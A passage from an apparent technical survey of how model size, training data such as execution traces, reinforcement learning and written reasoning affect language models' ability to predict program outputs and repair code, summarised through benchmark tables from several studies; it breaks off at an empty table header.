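The input-prediction scores are strangely low. The best open models of 2024 reached 47% on this task, and much stronger models are unlikely to do worse. The marking program may have accepted only the stored input and rejected other correct answers, so the low scores are weak evidence about the effect of size.

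Lin and Huang also looked for questions where the larger model had a stable advantage, meaning a success rate at least 60 percentage points higher over ten runs. Of 1,600 programming questions, they found 51 for the Qwen3 pair and 18 for the GPT-OSS pair. On nearly all questions, the two sizes performed about equally well or differed in only some runs. The larger models' average gains were much higher in chemistry, at 11 and 17 points. Chemistry questions draw more on recall, which may be part of the reason.

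To find out what the larger models did better, Lin and Huang had Gemini 3 Pro compare both models' written reasoning on the selected questions. On programming questions, the larger Qwen3 model more often updated every variable after each operation and checked the exact form of its answer. This is a plausible account of where tracing goes wrong, but the instructions identified the correct model and asked for two to five reasons for its success, so Gemini was bound to produce some. Lin and Huang did not run the same comparison on questions where the smaller model did better, which would have shown whether these behaviors are associated with model size.

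Model size can make a bigger difference on harder questions. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) gave models programs in a small C-like language, along with the language's formal rules. The models had to decide whether each program would run without an error and, if not, name the rule it broke, such as the one against dividing by zero. The six possible answers (no error or one of five kinds of error) each applied to an equal number of programs, so guessing gives about 17%.

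The next table shows accuracy when models answered without writing out their reasoning. People wrote the short programs (median 19 lines), and software generated the long ones (median 786 lines). In the "swapped" column, the rules exchange the meanings of familiar operators, so + means subtraction and − means addition.

| Model | Short programs | Short programs, swapped | Long programs |
|---|---|---|---|
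| Ministral 3 3B | 61% | 47% | 24% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 77% | 66% | 43% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 44% | 23% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 45% | 22% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 64% | 41% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 70% | 57% | 51% |

Accuracy rises with model size throughout the Ministral family, but less consistently in the Qwen series. On long programs, the two smallest Qwen models barely beat guessing, the 14-billion-parameter model does far better, and the 32-billion-parameter model scores 7 points lower than the 14-billion one.

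The effect of size also depends on the notation used to state the rules. The scores above come from prompts that use a notation called K. When Marinov and colleagues wrote the same rules in a more detailed notation, the same four Qwen models scored 23%, 55%, 83% and 92% on the same short programs. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised the score by 1 point with K and by 32 points with the more detailed notation.

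Once the Ministral models wrote out their reasoning, they scored 94%, 99% and 99% on short programs, which left almost no room for larger models to do better. On long programs they scored 55%, 82% and 88%. A benchmark of short functions could therefore miss the effect that size still has on longer code.

### SWE-PreTrain: the same comparison on repair tasks

*SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) provides one of the cleanest recent comparisons of model size, but it measures issue repair, not code reasoning or test generation. In issue repair, a model receives a real software project and a description of a problem, and must edit the code until the project's tests pass. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 such problems.

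Chai trained every model from random starting values, without first training on general text, on records of about 1.76 million sessions in which AI agents had worked on code. Each model went through the records once, about 63 to 65 billion tokens. Because the data stayed the same, training compute grew about fortyfold from the smallest model to the largest, so the experiment doesn't show the best way to use a fixed amount of compute.

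There were two series of models. One used a standard design and training recipe, and the other used a newer design and several other improvements, including a different way of splitting text into tokens. These are the results for three of the four sizes:

| Parameters | Standard recipe | Tuned recipe |
|---|---|---|
| about 23 million | 0 of 91 | 3 of 91 |
| about 340 million | 15 of 91 | 23 of 91 |
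| about 905 million | 25 of 91 | 34 of 91 |

The counts leave out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into the list of numbers that the model works with. This matters for tiny models, as the smallest tuned model has 22.8 million parameters without embeddings but 56.3 million in total.

Larger models solved more tasks under both recipes. At 905 million parameters, the tuned version solved 9 more tasks than the standard one, nearly as many as the standard recipe gained when the model grew from 340 to 906 million parameters. Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of two or three tasks could easily be luck.

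The 91 tasks are also easier than the full benchmark, because Chai selected problems that at least three small models had solved in earlier tests. One of the 22.8-million-parameter model's three successes was fixing a function that returned a dataset's original attributes instead of a copy. The problem description suggested this fix, but the model still had to find the right place in a real project and make the change, which took 25 tool calls.

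Chai stresses that no larger model directly guided the models' training. But much larger models presumably produced many of the recorded sessions, so the small models could still imitate the larger ones. The results show that a model with very few parameters can make some repairs after highly specialized training, and that more parameters still help when the training data is the same.

### When larger models did worse

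Larger models do not always do better, even within a family. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested this with a legal but unusual feature of Python, which lets a programmer exchange the names of built-in functions:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

Normally `len` measures length and `print` displays a result. The first line swaps the two names, so the correct way to finish the function is `len(print(x))`, not the usual `print(len(x))`.

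Miceli-Barone and colleagues made 1,000 such problems from real functions on GitHub. For each one, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the correct version and to the usual but incorrect one. Every model in this test gave the incorrect version a higher probability every time, so accuracy was zero at all sizes. "Worse" refers to how much higher that probability was.

In the GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT family, both trained mainly on ordinary text, this preference grew with size. It stayed mostly flat in CodeGen, a family of code models. It weakened with size in OpenAI's Codex, but only two Codex models were available, too few to establish a trend. In a separate test, chat models had to choose between the two versions. The two Claude models chose correctly 10 to 18% of the time, with the larger one ahead, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed below 4%.

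A likely explanation is that `print(len(x))` is extremely common in real code. A model that predicts ordinary code better gives it a higher probability, and the unusual first line is too weak a signal to overcome that. A model with lower loss on typical code can therefore do worse on the test. Size here also includes training data, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues treat the two together.

Nobody appears to have repeated this exact test on current models. The closest recent experiments swap operators instead of function names. Larger models didn't do worse in those experiments, but size alone often didn't solve the problem.

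In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models for the final value of every variable in short programs. They tested the models under the normal rules and with the meanings of operators swapped, and the prompt defined the swaps explicitly. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B scored 25 to 33% under the normal rules and 4 to 6% with swapped operators. Step-by-step reasoning raised their normal scores to between 68 and 77%, but they still scored no more than 8% with swapped operators.

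Some models trained to reason did far better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 to 98% with swapped operators, and GPT-5-mini scored 79%. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with reasoning training from DeepSeek scored only 2%, so its size and that training were not enough. Google and OpenAI have not disclosed the sizes of their models, so we can't tell from their scores whether size helped.

Size appears to help more in the swapped test from Marinov and colleagues, where scores rise from 47% to 75% across the Ministral family. But models can more easily pass this test without following the new rules. Multiplication and division are swapped, yet four of the five errors, such as using an undeclared variable, do not directly involve either operator. A model that handled everything except division by zero would score about 83%. The best score under the swap was 81%, even with written reasoning, so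 the larger models may have become better at finding ordinary errors without learning to override the usual meaning of the symbols.

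## What changes in training do at a fixed size

Training can change a model's score substantially without changing its parameter count. In one well-controlled experiment, researchers at Meta added records of program runs to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on output prediction rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its success rate at repairing real software did not change.

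### Learning from execution traces

Ordinary training data shows a model what code looks like but rarely what happens when the code runs. The line `out.append(x)` may appear in thousands of files, none of which mention what `out` contains afterwards. An execution trace fills this gap. It lists the lines of a program in the order in which the computer runs them, with the values of the variables after each one. This is a trace of the earlier example function, which drops repeated items and reverses the rest, for the input `[3, 1, 3]`:

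```
Line that runs            What changes
def f(items)              items = [3, 1, 3]
out = []                  out = []
for x in items            x = 3
if x not in out           nothing
out.append(x)             out = [3]
for x in items            x = 1
if x not in out           nothing
out.append(x)             out = [3, 1]
for x in items            x = 3
if x not in out           nothing (3 is already there)
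for x in items            nothing (no items left)
return out[::-1]          returns [1, 3]
```

In *CWM* (short for Code World Model), the Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) recorded traces like this for more than 120 million Python functions. The team generated inputs partly at random and partly with a language model, ran each function, and saved its local variables at every step. A training example is the source code followed by the trace, with an ellipsis replacing any unchanged value.

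The model learns from a trace as it does from any other text, by predicting the next token. To predict the value of `out` after the second `out.append(x)`, it has to combine the old value, `[3]`, with the effect of the line. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes this as learning a transition function, which takes the current state and an action (here, a line of code) and gives the next state. A model that has learned the transitions for common kinds of lines can apply them to programs it has never seen.

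Small errors still add up over a whole program. When the team's final model, which has 32 billion parameters, wrote out full traces for CRUXEval functions, it got about 97% of the individual states exactly right but only 88% of the final outputs.

### The Code World Model ablation

The Meta team ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They pretrained one 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, then continued its training in four separate versions, each on another trillion tokens with a different mix of data. By the 6ND formula, every version took about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, so the differences between them can't come from parameter count, token count or compute.

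| Data in the last trillion tokens | CRUXEval output | CRUXEval input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mix | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| + code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| + execution traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| + sessions of coding agents | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Each row keeps the additions from the rows above it. The team measured the CRUXEval scores right after this stage and the SWE-bench scores after a further round of fine-tuning.

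Traces added 29.3 points to output prediction, about twenty times the noise that Gu and colleagues estimated for CRUXEval, and 5.7 points to input prediction. The 0.2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is one problem out of 500. Each mix was trained only once, so the small differences could be due to variation between runs, but the 29.3-point gain is very unlikely to be.

The gains were largest on tasks that most resembled the training data. The trace of a short function ends with the value it returns, which is the answer to an output-prediction question. Traces run forward, so they are less like input prediction, which requires working backward from the result. Repairing a project requires finding the right file, interpreting a description of the problem and using tools. Traces contain none of these steps, but the agent sessions do, and training on those sessions raised the repair score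 by 3.7 points and output prediction by only 0.6.

A gain in code reasoning can therefore be large but narrow. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites these results as a reason to measure execution prediction separately from how well agents complete whole tasks.

Some questions about execution can fall outside what a model learns from traces. The Meta team collected 230 Python programs, half of which run forever on at least one input, and asked models which ones always stop. Answering "always stops" every time would score 50%. Without written reasoning, the team's final 32-billion-parameter model scored 37%, compared with 49% for Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. A recorded trace has to end, so it cannot show a program running forever. Both models scored about 94% when they reasoned before answering. This comparison is weaker evidence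 about traces than the ablation, because the two models also differ in many other ways.

### More code in the training data

Specializing a model in code is a much more common change than adding traces. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared Alibaba's general Qwen2.5 models with Qwen2.5-Coder models of the same sizes, which had further training focused on code. They used 200 output-prediction questions from CRUXEval, and the models answered directly, without writing out any reasoning:

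| Parameters | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 7.0% | 1.0% | −6.0 |
| 1.5B | 33.5% | 40.0% | +6.5 |
| 3B | 35.0% | 39.0% | +4.0 |
| 7B | 49.0% | 50.5% | +1.5 |
| 14B | 51.0% | 54.0% | +3.0 |

At every size from 1.5 billion parameters up, the Coder model scored slightly higher than the general model. With only 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any one gap. Size made more difference here than specialization. Going from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters added 14 points in the Coder series and 17.5 in the general one. Specialization could still make up for a modest difference in size, as the 1.5-billion-parameter Coder model scored 5 points higher than the 3-billion-parameter general model.

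The benefit of code training probably depends on how much code the original model was already trained on. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code. On the same 200 questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama scored 36.5%, and Llama 2 at the same size scored 17.5%. That 19-point gap is far larger than any in the Qwen2.5 pairs. Qwen2.5 is a newer model and had likely learned more about code before it was specialized for code.

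The reversal at 0.5 billion parameters occurred because the small Coder model usually copied the `??` that CRUXEval uses to mark the missing output, instead of replacing it with a value. It did so on 98.8% of the full set of 800 questions, compared with 58.1% for the general model. When the models gave a value, the Coder model was right 40.0% of the time and the general model 16.1%, but the Coder model gave only about ten values, about four of them correct.

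Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what a prompt asks, raised the small Coder model's score on the 200 questions by 26 points, to 27.0%, probably in large part by getting the model to answer at all. At 1.5 billion parameters, where copying was less of a problem, the instruction-tuned version scored 34.0%, 6 points below the version without it.

Chen and colleagues mainly studied what happens inside a model before it answers. They wrote 24,300 small programs with one-digit results and examined the list of numbers that represents the prompt's last token after each layer. They checked whether a simple classifier could read the correct digit from these numbers. Then they copied the numbers into a prompt without the code and checked whether the model's own remaining layers could produce the digit. In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the classifier could read the digit an average of 10.7 layers before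 the model's own layers could produce it.

For some wrong answers, the correct digit was readable at an early layer, but the model never turned it into a form its later layers could use. When Chen and colleagues reinserted the early-layer numbers near the end of the model, 22 to 38% of one group of these failures became correct. Code-specialized models failed less often overall and improved most on loops and nested function calls. At a fixed size, training may therefore help partly by improving how a model uses information it already works out.

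### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning can more directly target the skill of tracing execution. In *CodeReasoner*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) first reviewed 50 CRUXEval questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered wrongly. In 47 of them, the model explained the code correctly but made a mistake while tracing it. For example, one function had a loop that should run only if a word contains the letter "a", but the model entered the loop with the word "biec".

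Tang and colleagues then built a set of short programs for training. For each method of Python's built-in types, such as strings and lists, they had a language model write code that used it, sometimes with nested loops and conditions. They ran every program to check it. The model being trained first learned from 17,332 worked solutions by a larger model, QwQ-32B, and then practiced on 18,796 questions with reinforcement learning.

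In the second stage, the model writes five answers to each question. An answer earns a reward R of 2 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong or too long. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the five answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.98. The correct answers then get an advantage of about 1.22 and the wrong ones about −0.82, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from them.

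The next table shows results on CRUXEval output prediction and the average over eight tests. Four of the eight are input and output prediction on CRUXEval and on contest programs from LiveCodeBench. The other four come from REval, where the model predicts whether a given line will run, what value a variable has after a line, which line runs next, and what the program outputs.

| Model | CRUXEval output, before | After | Eight-test average, before | After |
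|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.0% | 85.6% | 59.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79.6% | 91.2% | 71.3% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.3% | 71.0% | 39.4% | 51.6% |

The trained 7-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 14-billion-parameter model on both measures. Training raised the smaller model's average by 18 points. It also improved the larger model, but by less, so the larger model's lead shrank from 12 points to 7.

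Neither stage did much alone for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first raised the average to 61.0% and the second to 60.0%, compared with 77.1% for both together. After the first stage, the model often wrote extremely long or repetitive reasoning, and its score on CRUXEval input prediction fell from 66.0% to 45.6%. Reinforcement learning corrected this because an answer that ran past the length limit earned no reward. Without the worked solutions, however, the model had learned too little about tracing for the rewards to help much.

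The trained 7-billion-parameter model also beat several much larger models on CRUXEval output prediction: Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (75.2%), Qwen2.5 72B (79.5%) and Llama 3 70B (63.7%). GPT-4o scored higher, at 90.5%. None of these models received the same training, so the comparison shows how well a small model can perform with specialized training, but gives little indication of how much better a larger model would do with the same training.

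The gains were uneven, though. On predicting which line runs next, the 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 49.7% to 51.4%, well below the 68.7% of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Llama 3 8B got much worse at giving the value of a variable, dropping from 38.8% to 12.9%. The training programs also resemble CRUXEval's functions, because language models wrote both and had to use Python's built-in operations. Tang and colleagues removed any program that shared a sequence of ten tokens with the test sets. This removes copies but not the general resemblance, which may have helped on CRUXEval in particular.

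### Rewarding correct steps

CodeReasoner's reward depends only on the final answer, so a model gets full credit for a correct result that it reached by faulty reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, also reward the steps in between. They have GPT-4o insert print statements at important points in a program, such as after a loop or before the function returns. In the example function, one of them would come right after the loop:

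```python
print(f'out: {out}')
```

For the input `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, the program prints `[3, 1, 2]` at this point. The model has to predict this value before it gives the final answer, `[2, 1, 3]`. If it predicts `[3, 1, 3, 2]` instead, it loses the reward for this step even if its final answer is right.

Training also gives more credit to steps that lead to further correct steps. For print statement i of n, the extra credit is

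creditᵢ = rᵢ × (1 + average of rᵢ₊₁ to rₙ)

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a program has four print statements and the model gets only the first two right. The first earns 1 × (1 + 1/3) ≈ 1.33, because one of the three later predictions is correct. The second earns 1, and the others earn nothing. If all four were right, the first would earn 2. The algorithm adds 0.3 times this credit to a comparison, like the one in CodeReasoner, of several attempts at the same print statement.

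Wang and colleagues compared this method with a reward for the final answer alone, using the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Final-answer reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval output | 88.0% | 91.6% |
| CRUXEval input | 86.5% | 90.5% |
| Value of a variable (REval) | 69.1% | 82.3% |
| Next line to run (REval) | 53.2% | 63.1% |

The improvement was greatest on questions about intermediate steps, which the new reward targets. Wang and colleagues also checked the intermediate values that models predicted. CodeReasoner got 85.6% of final answers right but only 63.5% of intermediate values, so many of its correct answers must have come from faulty traces. The model trained with step rewards got 80.7% of intermediate values right.

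Reinforcement learning raised the overall average at both sizes tested, from 72.5% to 85.8% at 7 billion parameters and from 77.4% to 89.3% at 14 billion. The larger model scored 4.9 points higher than the smaller one before reinforcement learning and 3.5 points higher after it.

These scores come from tests in which the programs still contained the print statements. When the 7-billion-parameter model answered the original questions without them, its average for the two CRUXEval tasks fell from 91.1% to 84.8%. CodeReasoner's average is 86.0% and GPT-4o's is 85.6%, so StepCodeReasoner's lead over both depends on the inserted statements. Even without the print statements, StepCodeReasoner scored higher than Qwen2.5 72B (77.1%) and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (79.3%).

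The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the two papers report different starting scores. Tang and colleagues report 61.0% on CRUXEval output prediction for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B before further training, while Wang and colleagues report 75.2%. StepCodeReasoner's final score of 91.6% is 31 points above the first figure and 16 above the second.

Little of the improvement carried over to writing code. On three code-writing benchmarks, Wang and colleagues report average scores of 63.4% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, 62.6% for CodeReasoner and 64.8% for StepCodeReasoner. As in the Meta ablation, a model can become much better at predicting what programs do while its other coding skills barely change.

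Extra compute explains very little of these gains. CodeReasoner's reinforcement learning produced no more than about 770 million tokens, based on five answers per question, two passes through the questions and at most 4,096 tokens per answer. Generating and training on these tokens would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for a 7-billion-parameter model, about a hundredth of a percent of the compute used to train each 8-billion-parameter version in the Meta ablation. This estimate excludes the compute used for QwQ-32B, which wrote the worked solutions.

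### When added training means added compute

Extra training can also be a large investment. The clearest recent example comes from agentic coding, in which a model works on a software project by reading files, running commands and editing code. This involves some code reasoning and often test writing, but the scores don't measure either skill separately.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Its tasks come from open-source projects, and solutions are graded on whether they are good enough to merge into the project. A solution earns points for the criteria it meets, but gets zero if it fails any essential one.

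Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) presents a model that the company built on Inkling-Small, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab. Both have 276 billion total and 12 billion active parameters, and the figures for the original match those in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Cognition first put the model through mid-training on a few trillion tokens of code, scientific articles and other text. It then applied reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. The last column of the table shows SWE-2, an earlier Cognition model with 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters:

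| Benchmark | Inkling-Small | SWE-2 Flash | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2% | 24.0% | 23.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 21.5% | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 17.4% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.9% | 20.0% | 27.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro v2 Hard | 56.5% | 89.9% | 90.6% |

On FrontierCode 2.0, the added training raised Inkling-Small to the level of SWE-2, a model ten times its size. Its 0.2-point lead is not meaningful, because Cognition has reported SWE-2's score as anywhere from 23.8% to 24.1% in its own posts. SWE-2 led on the other four benchmarks, by up to 13 points. Inkling-Small scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified before the added training, so the training built on considerable existing skill at repairing software.

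Parameter count stayed the same here, but training tokens and compute increased. With 12 billion active parameters, each trillion tokens of mid-training takes about 7.2 × 10²² FLOPs. If "a few trillion" means three, the total is 2.2 × 10²³, more than 40% of the compute used to train Gopher, and reinforcement learning adds to that. The jump from 3.2% to 24.0% shows that a model can improve greatly without more parameters, but not how much of the gain came from better data and how much from more compute. The Meta ablation separates the two by giving every version the same number of tokens.

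SWE-2 Flash's tie with SWE-2 lasted 20 days. Cognition had built SWE-2 by applying extra reinforcement learning to an existing model, Kimi K3. Its *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that training the same base further raised the score on FrontierCode 2.0 from 24.1% to 41.3%, again with no change in size. The larger model had therefore not reached the limit of what 2.8 trillion parameters could do when SWE-2 Flash matched it.

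Cognition improved two models that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning by training them further. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, up from 44.2% for its base model, Kimi K3. An older model built on Kimi K2.7 scored 42.3% on the same benchmark, up from 30.1% for its base. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, take the second result as evidence against a "post-training ceiling", the idea that a model soon stops benefiting from more training of this kind.

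These gains depend on the benchmark too. SWE-2.1 scores 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, more than twice Kimi K3.1's 19.9%, but it trails Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 50.0% to 59.7%.

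## What reasoning before the answer adds

A model can also score higher without further training if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In one 2026 study of program tracing, turning on this reasoning mode raised the same model's accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points. A 27-billion-parameter model with reasoning easily beat a 1.6-trillion-parameter model without it, but larger models that also reasoned still did clearly better on long runs and intermediate values.

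### Why written steps help

This loop is a slightly shortened version of one from that study:

```python
cnt0 = cnt1 = ans = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        cnt0, cnt1 = 1, cnt0 + cnt1
    else:
        cnt0, cnt1 = cnt1, cnt0 + 1
    ans += cnt1
print(ans)
```

For the input `00110`, the variables have these values after each pass through the loop:

| Character | cnt0 | cnt1 | ans |
|---|---|---|---|
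| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Each row in a trace of a loop depends on the row above it. A model that answers directly has to get from the code to the start of its answer in a single pass through its layers. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 64 layers for Qwen3.8-27B, and that number is the same whether the loop runs five times or 5,000. If the model writes out each row, it can read that row when working out the next, so each new row requires only one more update, however long the loop is.

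Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made this argument precise for transformers, the design behind most language models. Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many calculations a transformer can do in sequence, but writing T steps raises that limit to T. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, provided that the list of numbers representing each token grows slightly with the length of the input.

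What a transformer can compute depends on how many steps it writes before answering. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough to simulate a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and updates its state. If a standard conjecture holds, a transformer cannot do this in general without written steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with no limit on its steps can simulate any computer program by storing the program's memory in the text it generates.

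These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them, so Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One layer was enough to tell whether a list contains an odd number of ones, which a network can work out in parallel. The other three tasks, such as combining a long series of shuffles, seem to require working in order. For these, a few layers were enough when the models wrote out steps, but without written steps they needed many layers or failed altogether.

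### How far models get without writing

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested much larger models on a very simple task. The prompt assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of several common words, and the model had to add up the numbers for a list of those words. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, could not handle more than six words with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120 words, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. Sinha and colleagues note that a network could in theory add the numbers in parallel, so the failures without reasoning don't prove a limit of the design.

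Size still helped when the models kept a running total and received one word per turn. Apart from the two 4-billion-parameter models, all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time, yet the larger ones lasted for more turns. If a model has a constant chance p of getting each step right, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

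This gives about 69 steps for p = 99% and 138 for p = 99.5%. The half-point gain doubles the length of the run, though it would barely change the score on a short test.

In practice, p fell as the run went on. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a model's earlier turns, it made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models without reasoning still had this problem, but Qwen3 models with reasoning did not.

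### The exact-output and checkpoint-state study

The loop above comes from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, published in October 2026. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs. Of these cases, 318 use hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, 22 use problems from another contest collection, and 30 use textbook algorithms. The last 30 give different inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks.

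Each case has four tasks. For the example loop, they are:

1. **Short output:** predict what the program prints for `00110`. The answer is 9.
2. **Long output:** predict what it prints when the input is `01` repeated 501 times. The answer is 251,502.
3. **State inside the loop:** give the values of certain variables after 501 of the 1,002 passes. Here `ans` is 63,250 and `cnt1` is 500.
4. **State after the loop:** give the same variables once the loop ends. Now `ans` is 251,502 and `cnt1` is 2.

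The models saw only the code and the input, and could not use tools or run anything. They answered each question once, in a fresh session. The researchers tested three models with reasoning on and off, and GLM-5.3 only with reasoning on, for seven settings in all:

| Model | Reasoning | Short output | Long output | State inside loop | State after loop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | on | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 74.8% |
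| GPT-5.6 Sol | off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | on | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | on | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | on | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

These scores exclude the 49 of 11,200 requests that got no response. Counting them as wrong lowers each score by at most 0.8 points.

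Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 33.1 points for Qwen3.8-27B, 49.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each comparison uses the same model with and without reasoning, so parameter count cannot explain the gains.

On short outputs, Qwen3.8-27B scored 82.0% with reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 19.2% without it. Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though the study used a later release, presumably of the same size. Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning also beat GPT-5.6 Sol run without reasoning on all four tasks, but OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

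However, the smaller model may well have done more arithmetic. Suppose the prompt is 1,000 tokens long and each token takes two operations per active parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then needs about 9.8 × 10¹³ operations to process the prompt and give a short answer. If Qwen3.8-27B generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning first, it needs about 5.9 × 10¹⁴, six times as many.

### Where the larger models kept their lead

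With reasoning on for both, DeepSeek-V4-Pro led Qwen3.8-27B by 9.5 points on short outputs, 26.8 on long outputs and 36.3 on values inside the loop. GLM-5.3 led Qwen3.8-27B by 5.2, 20.3 and 19.7 points on the same measures. A benchmark of short outputs alone would have greatly understated how far the 27-billion-parameter model trailed the other two.

Size is only one possible reason for these leads, because the models come from different developers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists 40 billion active parameters out of 753 billion for GLM-5.3, so by active parameters it is only about one and a half times as large as Qwen3.8-27B.

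With reasoning off, the larger model's lead in tracing code nearly disappeared. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 7.0 points higher than Qwen3.8-27B on short outputs and 1.5 points higher on long ones, and both scored almost zero on intermediate values.

The longer inputs were clearly harder. Across 2,397 pairs of short and long questions about the same Python code, 528 answers went from right to wrong with the longer input and 147 went from wrong to right. But a longer input can change the numbers involved, the branches the program takes and the length of the answer, as well as the number of steps. After adjustment for the task and the model, there was no clear link between errors and the number of steps: each doubling of the steps raised the odds of an error by about 5%, with a 95% interval from −1% to 11%.

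One reason may be that models don't always have to trace every step. In the example, `ans` is 2 after the first `01`, then 6, 12 and 20, so after m pairs it is m(m + 1), which gives 501 × 502 = 251,502 for 501 pairs. The researchers point out that a correct answer doesn't show whether a model followed the loop or found such a formula. In a small side experiment on 12 hard programs, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct relation of this kind. In one answer format, it got 26 of 36 answers right with the relation and 24 without it. In another format, it got 24 right either way. Some answers stated the relation correctly but then made an arithmetic error or miscopied a value.

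On the NetworkX routine, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and no other setting got any right.

The researchers caution that reasoning settings and token budgets differ between providers. They requested "high" reasoning from every model, but Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 lists "max" as a higher level. Qwen documents only low, medium and "xhigh" for Qwen3.8-27B, so it is unclear what requesting "high" did for that model. "Off" meant minimal reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the other two.

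The researchers also had no record of how many tokens each model used or whether a provider cut its reasoning short. This matters for the size comparison because, with reasoning on, about 27% of Qwen3.8-27B's responses and 25% of GLM-5.3's did not follow the required answer format, compared with 1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Correct answers in the wrong format still counted, but some incorrect answers may reflect a token limit or a formatting problem rather than poor tracing. The programs are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

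### Two sizes from one family

*DeepSeek-V4* offers a cleaner comparison of size, though not on output prediction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens and the Pro model on 33 trillion, and tested both with reasoning off and at its maximum:

| Benchmark | Flash, off | Pro, off | Flash, max | Pro, max |
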